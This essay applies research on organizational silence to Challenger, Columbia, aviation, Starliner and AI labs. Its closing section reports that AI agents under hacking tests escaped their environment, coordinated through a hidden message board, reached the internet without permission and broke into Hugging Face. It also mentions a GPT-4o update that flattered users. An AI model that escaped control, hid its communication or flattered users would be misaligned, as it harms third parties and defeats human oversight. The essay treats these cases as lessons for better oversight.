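# Organizational silence before accidents, and its bearing on AI labs

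## How employees come to withhold concerns

Organizational silence occurs when employees widely withhold information about problems because they share a belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management professors at New York University, introduced the term in *Organizational silence* (2000). Accident investigators have described something like it in the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and it also occurs in financial scandals. Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin, in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), cite the testimony of Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, who described "a culture of intimidation" in a firm where many people knew the finances were shaky.

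Silence here means withholding a concern. The organizational psychologist Michael Knoll points out in *Silence in Organizations* (2021) that someone who says yes in a meeting but privately thinks no is silent, while someone who has noticed nothing is not. The companion term, voice, means telling someone with the power to act about a problem, concern or idea.

Employees withhold concerns partly out of timidity. People generally dislike delivering bad news, which psychologists call the "mum effect", and hierarchy seems to make this stronger. In older studies that Milliken and colleagues review, subordinates toned down the bad news they gave their superiors. Those who wanted promotion and distrusted their supervisor probably did so most, though the evidence is inconsistent.

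Timidity varies from person to person, so it does not easily explain a workplace where nearly everyone knows about a problem, discusses it in private and says nothing to the boss. To understand such workplaces, Morrison and Milliken asked why the usual response in many organizations is "for employees (en masse) to remain silent", rather than why particular employees keep quiet. They attribute the silence to how managers run the organization and how employees, talking among themselves, interpret this.

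### The model of 2000

The process begins with managers' fear of negative feedback. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their paper, Morrison and Milliken note that most people avoid criticism if they can, and otherwise dismiss it or attack its source. Managers may have more reason than most to do this, since they need to look competent. Criticism from subordinates is the hardest to take, and managers tend to see it as less accurate and more threatening to their standing than criticism from their own bosses.

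Along with the fear, managers hold some beliefs that they seldom state. They assume that employees are self-interested and dislike effort, and so can't be trusted. They also assume that management knows best about anything important, and that agreement is healthy while dissent should be avoided. Morrison and Milliken expect these beliefs to grow stronger when the same top managers have worked together for years, or when they differ from their staff in age, gender or ethnicity. They expect tall hierarchies to have the same effect, because senior people in them rarely meet junior ones.

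A manager who thinks this way has little reason to ask employees anything. Decision-making becomes centralized, staff surveys become rare, and nobody builds channels for information to travel upward. When an employee objects to a planned change, the manager assumes that the employee feels threatened by it or has not understood it. The manager reacts to people who bring bad news with annoyance or open hostility. If the manager does seek opinions, it is from people likely to agree. These beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because employees who feel shut out become less committed and less trusting, as the manager suspected they were.

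Employees then interpret all this together, using limited, second-hand information. Suppose a colleague dissents in a meeting and soon afterwards misses a promotion. The two events may be unrelated, but as the story spreads, people come to believe that dissent hurts their chances of promotion. Such beliefs spread most easily among people who are similar to one another, stay in their jobs and depend on each other's work.

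Morrison and Milliken call the result a climate of silence, a shared belief that speaking up is risky or not worth the effort. Their argument holds even if the belief is inaccurate, and they expect that it is often exaggerated.

When employees withhold concerns, the organization loses the negative feedback it needs to catch errors. Mistakes persist and may grow, and top managers may take the silence for consensus. Asking employees directly may not help much, because they can filter their answers. Since nobody discusses the silence, managers who notice that their staff seem disengaged may blame poor motivation.

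Morrison and Milliken assembled this theory from earlier research on feedback, groups and communication, but did not test it. They cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. The survey suggests that the perception is common, but doesn't show what causes it.

The first step in this explanation, managers' fear, looks like the weakest. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice*, a business school's digest of later research, disputes that managers avoid input mainly because they feel threatened by it. Managers often see no point in asking because they lack the authority to act on what they would hear, or have short-term targets that leave no room for it. Confident managers also often seek less feedback than insecure ones, the opposite of what we would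 expect if fear were the cause. The later steps may still hold, because employees whose boss never asks can draw the same conclusion whatever the boss's reason. But the remedy would be different, since reassuring managers achieves little if they have no power to change anything.

### What the interviews and the hospital wards add

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people in full-time jobs, all part-time MBA students, for 25 to 45 minutes each. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up in their current job. The issue they most often kept quiet about was the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent), followed by problems with how the organization worked (35 percent). A man at a not-for-profit said, "When there are holes in the research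 process, we generally don't say anything."

They cited social consequences more often than punishment. Thirty percent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5 percent feared damaging a relationship they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, 22.5 percent feared punishment such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20 percent did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else. Milliken and colleagues think the social consequences matter because they compound, with a badly labelled person losing colleagues' trust, then their cooperation, and eventually the ability to do the job well.

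Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the issue and were uneasy about raising it too. That fits a collective account of silence, though it relies on the respondents' impressions of their colleagues. The sample was small, fairly young and made up of volunteers who knew the topic beforehand. The 85 percent is the share of people who had held something back at least once, so it is weak evidence of what share of problems goes unreported.

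A 1996 study by Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, provided better evidence that climate affects the flow of information, though it seemed at first to have gone wrong. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* compared eight hospital units drawn at random from two urban teaching hospitals. According to Psych Safety's digest of the same name, trained investigators spent six months identifying drug errors from patient charts, visits to the units and confidential reports. Separately, 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists filled in a survey about their unit. Edmondson expected the better-led units to have fewer errors.

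Hospital units whose staff thought better of their nurse manager had higher rates of detected errors. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and had a correlation of 0.74 with ratings of the manager's coaching. Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the well-led units were more willing to report errors, so the investigators counted more of them.

Errors that came to light only because somebody volunteered them correlated at 0.79 with coaching. For errors that also showed up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight units. This is roughly the pattern to expect if good managers increase reporting, and an odd one if they increase mistakes. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one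 unit out of place. Still, eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson conceded that she could not separate errors made from errors detected, so she could not tell whether the open units also made fewer mistakes.

This work led to the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors and raise problems without being punished or humiliated. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that managers in punitive wards tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse recalled feeling like a badly behaved two-year-old after a mistake. In wards that were more open about mistakes, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own errors.

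Edmondson stressed that the effect belongs to small work groups, typically of four to twenty people, rather than to the culture of the whole organization. This is hard to square with Morrison and Milliken's account, which attributes silence mostly to top management, because two wards under the same executives can have quite different climates. An executive who compared the wards by their reported errors might well praise the one where staff were less willing to report them.

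### Beliefs that nobody tests

Employees' current managers also explain only part of their silence. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) report four studies of the beliefs people hold about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In interviews at a large corporation, they found such beliefs even behind people's reluctance to offer suggestions meant to help the company. They then used a survey to check whether the beliefs were held more widely, and developed measures for five of them in two further studies. Scores on these measures helped predict silence even after accounting for other factors.

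A reader's notes on the paper *Implicit voice theories* (2012) list five rules about speaking up, paraphrased here: assume the boss is attached to whatever you want to criticize; don't speak without solid data or a solution; don't go over the boss's head; don't embarrass the boss; and expect to suffer for speaking up. People who follow these rules may stay silent without feeling afraid. Speaking up "seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place", according to a line from the study quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*.

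James Detert wrote for the World Economic Forum (2022) that such beliefs lead people to censor themselves "in situations where it might actually be safe to speak up". Speaking up isn't always safe, and some of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had watched coworkers suffer for it. But employees who never speak up never test their beliefs about the risk. Those beliefs can presumably outlast the manager who first gave grounds for them, so a friendlier successor may wait a long time to hear bad news.

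### Uselessness and danger are different problems

Morrison and Milliken treat the beliefs that speaking up is useless and that it is dangerous as parts of one climate. Later work suggests that the two beliefs have different effects. In a meta-analysis, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found that voice and silence correlate at only −0.15. If silence were just the absence of voice, the correlation should be close to −1.

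On any single issue a person either speaks or does not, but over many issues, how much they say doesn't determine how much they withhold. Somebody can raise a dozen concerns a month and still withhold the two that matter most, while a colleague with few concerns raises little and withholds nothing.

Voice and silence also respond to different things. Psych Safety's digest of the same title reports that the meta-analysis covered 162 papers and compared two predictors, psychological safety and perceived impact (the sense that speaking up will change something). Perceived impact accounted for 67 percent of the variation in voice that the analysis could predict, and psychological safety for 28 percent. For silence, the corresponding shares were 11 percent and 85 percent. A six-month panel study found the same pattern. So a manager who visibly acts on suggestions will probably hear more of them,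 but may still not hear the ones employees are afraid to raise.

It is unclear whether the belief that speaking up is futile or the belief that it will be punished does more damage in practice. *The Bridge*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), mentions some evidence that apathy is more common than fear. Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 people, of whom ten mentioned futility and nine mentioned punishment, a difference too small to settle the question.

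Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence* describes Morrison's 2023 review of 158 papers as showing an active field with some large gaps. Findings on leadership are so scattered that Morrison called it "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders". In one study, employees with more access to formal channels such as suggestion boxes used them for helpful ideas but became more selective, holding back anything that might upset the group. A 33-country study linked a culture's deference to authority with silence out of resignation, but found no link with silence out of fear.

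Two of the gaps in this research bear directly on accidents. The standard questionnaires do not ask about reporting misconduct, harassment or fraud, so there is the least research where the stakes are high. *Tell us how it is*, a review of voice and silence among academics, also cites Morrison's point that few studies look at any influence on voice and silence beyond leaders' behavior. Researchers have therefore tested what the 2000 model says about centralized decisions and missing channels much less than what it says about bosses.

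### Ten people and one fault

A made-up example shows why it matters so much whether silence is shared. Suppose ten people notice the same fault, and each has a probability of 0.15 of reporting it. (The number is an illustration and has nothing to do with the 85 percent in the interviews.)

If the ten witnesses each have a 0.85 chance of keeping quiet and decide independently, the chance that nobody speaks is 0.85^10, or about 0.20, so management hears of the fault about four times in five. If a shared climate makes all ten decide alike, the chance that nobody speaks rises to 0.85.

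On average, 1.5 of the ten people speak up whether they decide independently or alike, and a survey asking each of them "how likely are you to report a fault?" would give identical results in both cases. But when they decide alike, having many witnesses no longer protects against silence. With twenty people instead of ten, the chance that nobody speaks up falls to about 4 percent if they decide independently, but stays at 85 percent if they decide alike. Real groups fall somewhere in between, and nobody has measured where.

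### Withheld, unrelayed and overruled concerns

One report often isn't enough, contrary to the assumption in the example. When an organization fails to act on a danger that some of its people saw, it helps to ask how far their concern got.

A *withheld* concern is one that someone has but doesn't share with anyone able to act on it. This is silence in the strict sense, and the research above is mostly about it. The remedy is to make speaking up safer and to show that it changes things. If Sherf and colleagues are right, these are two separate tasks.

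An *unrelayed* concern is one that somebody voices but never reaches the person who decides. For example, an engineer tells the team lead, who softens the concern, forgets it, or judges it too minor to pass on. If a warning must go through three managers and each passes on four in five warnings intact, only about half of all warnings arrive. Urging the engineer to speak up doesn't help, because the engineer already has. A route around the chain of command might help, such as the organizational ombudsman that Milliken and colleagues suggest.

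An *overruled* concern is one that the decision-maker hears and rejects. The rejection is sometimes right, since many concerns turn out to be unfounded. When it is wrong, neither psychological safety nor a better reporting channel would have changed the outcome, because the decision-maker already had the information. The remedy has to lie in how the decision is made: who makes it, what they must show before going ahead, and whether anyone independent of them can stop it.

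Employees can also come to withhold concerns they would once have raised. Those who see a few objections ignored may conclude, as Morrison and Milliken warn, that management ignores all of them. So if a manager overrules a concern without explaining why, employees may not raise the next one.

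## What Challenger and Columbia show about silence and accidents

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. The boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

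By then, engineers had been objecting to the joint for more than eight years. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the objections to September 1977, when Glenn Eudy, a chief engineer at Marshall, urged that the design be corrected. The next month Leon Ray, another Marshall engineer, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. Ray's branch chief later signed and sent two memos Ray had written, and the commission found no reply to either.

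Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, was the most persistent objector at Thiokol. After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found a joint in the booster's nozzle where the first O-ring had never sealed and the backup had begun to erode. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. He warned that failure would mean "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a team to work on the problem.

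Boisjoly voiced this concern, and it reached someone who could act. Lund announced a task force three weeks later, but by October its members were complaining that the rest of the company was obstructing them. One of them, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" Thiokol had formally accepted the concern but largely overruled it by continuing to supply motors. In August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall had also briefed NASA headquarters. They described the erosion in detail and urged faster work on it, but concluded that it was "safe to continue flying". The briefing informed headquarters of the damage, but with much less alarm than the engineers felt.

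Ebeling did withhold one concern from people who could have acted on it. By December he thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He told the other members of the task force, but they couldn't stop the shipments. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. The coldest previous launch had an O-ring temperature of 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had got past the first seal and blackened the grease behind it. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's engineers presented their worries to NASA by teleconference on the evening of the 27th, and that Lund recommended against launching below 53°F.

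The NASA managers on the call did not like this. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, disputed the reasoning and said something to the effect that NASA might now have to wait until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting, with photographs and a sketch, until each saw he was getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, had heard the objection repeatedly from the people who held it, but they overruled it and decided to recommend the launch.

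Lund later explained that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove that, and probably nobody could have. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, remarked to Boisjoly that five of the joints did not fail even on Challenger's last flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

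When Thiokol came back on the line with its new recommendation, Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle projects manager at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody answered. This was the closest thing to organizational silence that evening, but it is a weak example. Boisjoly testified that he had already had his say and that managers were entitled to decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended and was told that it was not his concern. Still, the NASA managers had not heard Thiokol's private discussion, so one sentence from Boisjoly then would have told them that the engineers had not changed their minds.

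After that, the concern went no higher than Marshall. The launch decision belonged to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, and above him to Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at headquarters. Reinartz's deputy had suggested alerting Aldrich, but Reinartz decided against it. Around 11:30 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but apparently did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

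### Columbia and the missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. The foam was up to 27 inches long and moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle, according to a NASA case study (2011). Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

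During the flight nobody knew how badly the foam had damaged the wing, and several engineers wanted the military to photograph it in orbit. Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed launch footage, made the first request. He asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager with the security clearance to arrange the photographs, and Hale agreed to look into it. The investigators counted three such requests and at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, in a tally reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

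Wald and Schwartz (2003) reported in the New York Times article *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* that Linda Ham, the leader of the mission management team, had not known of any of the three requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which published its findings later that month, gave a more complicated account. Ham did hear that somebody wanted images. She asked several senior colleagues whether they needed them, and ended the effort when none of them did. She did not ask the engineers who were assessing the debris strike. The request reached her without a name or a reason, so she did not learn of the concern behind it. The engineers, however, took the answer as a considered refusal.

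One of those engineers was Rodney Rocha. He asked for images through his own engineering department, but Paul Shack, an executive there, replied that NASA was "not requesting any outside imaging help", CBS News reported. Rocha then drafted an e-mail to colleagues calling this the wrong answer, "bordering on irresponsible", and warning of "potentially grave hazards". In the draft, which SpaceRef published as *Draft email from Rodney Rocha regarding possible damage to Columbia* (2003), he reminded them of NASA's own safety posters: "If it's not safe, say so."

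Rocha never sent the e-mail. He told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that he did not want to jump the chain of command, and that he would defer to management because he had already raised the matter with Shack. He withheld the e-mail only after voicing a milder version of his concern and being turned down. His reason is close to one of the unspoken rules in Detert and Edmondson's research, that one doesn't go over the boss's head.

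The board found that, as in 1986, engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Managers wanted evidence of a mandatory need for images, but without images the engineers had no good way to tell how serious the damage was. Mission control's e-mail to the astronauts about the foam also left out some NASA experts' misgivings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger*.

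Photographs might not have saved the crew. The board had NASA study whether the shuttle Atlantis, which was already being prepared for its own mission, could have rescued them. The board judged a rescue difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage within the first week.

### Accidents without anyone hiding anything

Challenger and Columbia fit poorly with the claim that silence is a precondition for accidents, because in both cases engineers voiced the central concern while there was still time to act. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the decision to launch needed neither silence nor misconduct. In her account, managers and engineers mostly followed the rules, and their organization's rules and habits led them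 to a terrible mistake.

Vaughan calls the first part of this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers see an unexpected result, analyze it, find a reason to tolerate it, and fly again. They then use the tolerated result as the standard for judging the next one.

According to the Rogers Commission, the designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned away 0.053 inches of one. Analysis later put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, a limit that later tests raised to 0.125. The damage therefore seemed to lie within a margin, though at first a thin one. On the April 1985 flight, a ring in the nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Marshall formally barred further launches until someone had dealt with the problem, but Mulloy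 waived the bar for every flight that followed. The reasoning was that the leak test on that joint, at 100 pounds per square inch, had been too weak to reveal a bad seal, and that later joints had passed a test at 200.

But the leak test itself blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. When the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 12 percent of flights had trouble in the nozzle joint. That rose to 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200. Thiokol and NASA knew about the holes and accepted them for the sake of a reliable test.

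The other part of Vaughan's explanation is structural secrecy, in which the division of labor, the reporting rules and the volume of paperwork cause information to be lost without anyone concealing it. Marshall did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office received no anomaly reports about it. The readiness paperwork for Challenger was several inches thick and did not mention the O-rings. Five days before the launch, someone mistakenly recorded the erosion problem as closed after a request from Thiokol. Brian Russell, an engineer, explained why he had proposed closing it while his team was still looking for a fix: "Because I was asked to do it." When Mulloy was asked whom he had told about the erosion, he said "Everyone, sir", and may well have believed it.

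Normalization is a rival explanation to silence because it removes the concern that people would otherwise voice or withhold. A manager who has come to see scorched O-rings as normal has no concern to withhold, and so is not silent in Knoll's sense.

Vaughan's account fits the years of flights before Challenger better than the night before the launch. Mulloy defended himself as Vaughan would predict, testifying that the launch had violated no criteria and that the O-rings were a matter for his level of management. But Reinartz's deputy thought Aldrich should know, and Aldrich testified that the program's rules required critical problems to go up to him. The commission saw a tendency at Marshall to "contain potentially serious problems" instead of passing them on. This tendency is compatible with structural secrecy but sounds more deliberate.

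Columbia is a better fit. The Los Angeles Times noted that foam had been falling off the tank for almost 20 years, and NASA had grown used to it. The debris strike on Columbia was the largest in the program's history, but many managers still saw it as a maintenance problem.

### Cockpit recordings

Two shuttle accidents are too few to show how often silence precedes a disaster. Aviation has many more cases, and cockpit recorders capture what crews said before they knew the outcome. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, collected cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. They coded 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers for whether each turn raised a hazard and how others responded.

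Crew members raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents, and on average about 14 percent of what they said raised one. In 82 accidents, other crew members always responded well, and in 33 they repeatedly ignored or dismissed a concern. On one cargo flight, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were looking for a strobe light near the runway. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

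Noort and colleagues conclude that researchers have wrongly assumed that accidents come from a simple lack of speaking up, and that they should pay more attention to listening. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs some care because in nearly half of the accidents everyone listened and the aircraft still crashed. Sometimes the warning came too late, as when a co-pilot remarked on the birds ahead, and sometimes nothing could be done, as when ice had wrecked the engines. Poor listening was associated with less speaking up, but it explained only about 4 percent of the variation between flights.

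The study also sets a low bar for speaking up, counting remarks like "Lot of birds here." A crew that mentioned one hazard may have kept quiet about another, and a recorder can't pick up a concern that nobody voiced. This limitation matters if, as Sherf and colleagues found, how much people say is nearly unrelated to how much they withhold. The study's reliability check covered only two transcripts. Pilots in a failing aircraft also have an unusually strong reason to speak, since they will die if nobody acts. An engineer in a Utah office has to weigh a danger to other people against a career, so the near-universal speaking up in cockpits probably doesn't extend to offices.

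### Comparing accidents only with accidents

Another weakness of this evidence is that almost all of it comes from things that went wrong. Most people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had at some point kept an important issue from their bosses, so an investigator could probably find withheld concerns in almost any workplace, and after an accident these concerns look like causes. To know whether silence makes accidents more likely, we would need to know how common it is in similar organizations that had no accident, and hardly anyone investigates those.

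The managers who discussed Challenger's O-rings made the same mistake with temperature. They compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Nobody had compared these numbers, although they had not been withheld.

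Research on silence mostly lacks data from cases that didn't end in accidents. Noort and colleagues had no transcripts from normal flights or close calls, which airlines guard carefully, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude. It makes at least one of their results hard to interpret, which is that crews spoke up less in accidents after about 1981, when airlines began training them to work better as teams. The training may have failed, or it may have worked, so that crews who spoke up and listened landed safely and never entered the data. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, partly address this by including near misses among their 45 transcripts. They find that engaging with a concern helps a crew understand a developing danger, and so may avert an accident. But their study is small and qualitative, and it doesn't measure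 how much difference listening makes.

Hindsight makes the warnings seem stronger than they did at the time. The night before Challenger's launch, Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern, and somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal at 75°F. Rocha's draft worried mainly about the tiles and the landing gear, whereas the fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge. The officials who testified that they would have stopped Challenger's launch were speaking after seven people had died. William Lucas, Marshall's director, had been told early that morning that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching, and he did not pass it on. He later said that he would have felt differently with "the advantage at that time of the testimony" he had since heard, which is probably true.

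### Starliner

In June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts on the first crewed test flight of Starliner, a capsule built by Boeing. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station, and it docked only after four of them were working again. Managers and engineers argued for weeks about whether the astronauts could safely come home in it. NASA decided against it, and the capsule landed empty that September. The investigation, which NASA released in February 2026, is unusual because it closely examines an organization after a failure that killed nobody.

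Investigators looking into the problems with Boeing's Starliner capsule interviewed 66 people, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. They found that strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew program had presented data so optimistically that some colleagues took it for lobbying. This "discouraged dissenting views", and one person compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings. Some felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Roberto (2026), a management scholar who had studied Columbia's last flight, saw many of the same problems in the Starliner case.

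The reforms after Columbia were supposed to prevent this. The Columbia board had wanted a technical authority independent of the program's budget and schedule, and NASA set one up in modified form. Two decades later, some of NASA's engineers still felt that they bore the burden of proof. These are people's recollections of a bitter dispute, and we can't tell from the investigation how many others in the program would have agreed. Still, their accounts make it hard to argue that the reforms permanently changed the culture.

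The reforms may have done better at getting concerns to the people who decide. In 2003 engineers could not get a photograph taken, but in 2024 the objectors took part in the discussions, though the meetings were unpleasant, and NASA chose the cautious option. It was a good choice, because another thruster failed on the way down and left a single backup for that axis of control. Losing that backup would have killed anyone on board. It is less clear whether the reforms deserve the credit, since NASA also had another company's spacecraft available to bring the astronauts home.

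The decision to launch Starliner looks more like Vaughan's normalization than like silence. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had suggested that they might overheat. NASA knew this and accepted the risk without resolving the cause. The official launch date was also less than six months away for 41 months of the five years before the crewed launch. NASA now doesn't plan to fly astronauts on Starliner until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

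## How concerns are raised, lost and discouraged in AI labs

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticizing the company for life. Few people knew about the policy before then, according to The Information. The agreement also barred people who signed it from discussing the agreement itself, so they could not explain why they were keeping quiet.

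Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign, although he expected to forfeit about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the policy in May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that Altman had signed corporate documents with similar terms in 2023. Within about a week, OpenAI dropped the policy, promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, and released most former employees from their promise.

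Employees usually have to guess how dangerous it is to speak up, but these people could read the risk in their contract. The contract also gave everyone who left the same reason to keep quiet, so having more worried ex-employees did not make it much more likely that the public would hear from one, as in the example of ten witnesses who all decide alike. It probably did less to silence people still working at OpenAI, since many seem to have learned of it only when they left. It mostly affected outsiders, who could not tell whether former staff had no complaints or were afraid to voice them.

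In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had included non-disparagement terms. He said that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns, and that people who had signed them were free to say that they had. Less is public about the agreements at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

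On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name.

The signatories argued that AI companies had a great deal of private information about the risks of their systems and only weak duties to share it with governments. Without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies themselves, which might be failing to act. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much, because they "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks were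 not yet regulated. For example, an engineer who thought a lab was testing a dangerous model too hastily might have no legal violation to report.

The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments. The first was to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, and not to retaliate against critics through their equity. The second was to give people a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. The third was to support a culture of open criticism in which staff could also speak to the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth was not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

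The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would presumably be the one to judge whether the other processes had failed. The signatories partly conceded this point, accepting that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it before going public.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline it had introduced that April. Google declined to comment. No company seems to have publicly adopted all four commitments.

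That summer, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained about the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*, a group of senators led by Brian Schatz then asked Altman about agreements that might have stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators. The senators were also responding to employees' warnings that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model, GPT-4o.

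### The update that felt "off"

A smaller but better documented failure also involved GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a public account that May, OpenAI said that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the company's automated evaluations looked good, and a small number of users had liked the new version in a trial. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

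The testers did speak up, but the people deciding on the release overruled them. Like Roger Boisjoly before Challenger's launch, they had a worry they could not quantify, and the decision depended on numbers. One of the unspoken rules in Detert and Edmondson's research is not to speak up without solid data. These testers spoke up without it, but others may have had the same feeling and kept it to themselves, which OpenAI's account would not reveal.

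### Who knew what before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the first sighting was around 26 May, when an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's chronology does not record whom the team told or whether anyone decided anything.

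On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were using a message board to move through the network, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also recounts. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of some software in the research network. They took it offline, and over two days OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

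The gap between 27 June and 5 July is the clearest case of a concern, or at least information, not being passed on. Responders knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders who needed to know still did not. The advice of 27 June looks more like poor judgment, because the people who gave it had the main facts. They may not have been worried at all. Someone who runs hacking tests expects to see hacking, and may regard an alert about it as normal, much as NASA's managers came to regard scorched O-rings. OpenAI concluded that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which would make it easy for each team to assume it was another team's problem.

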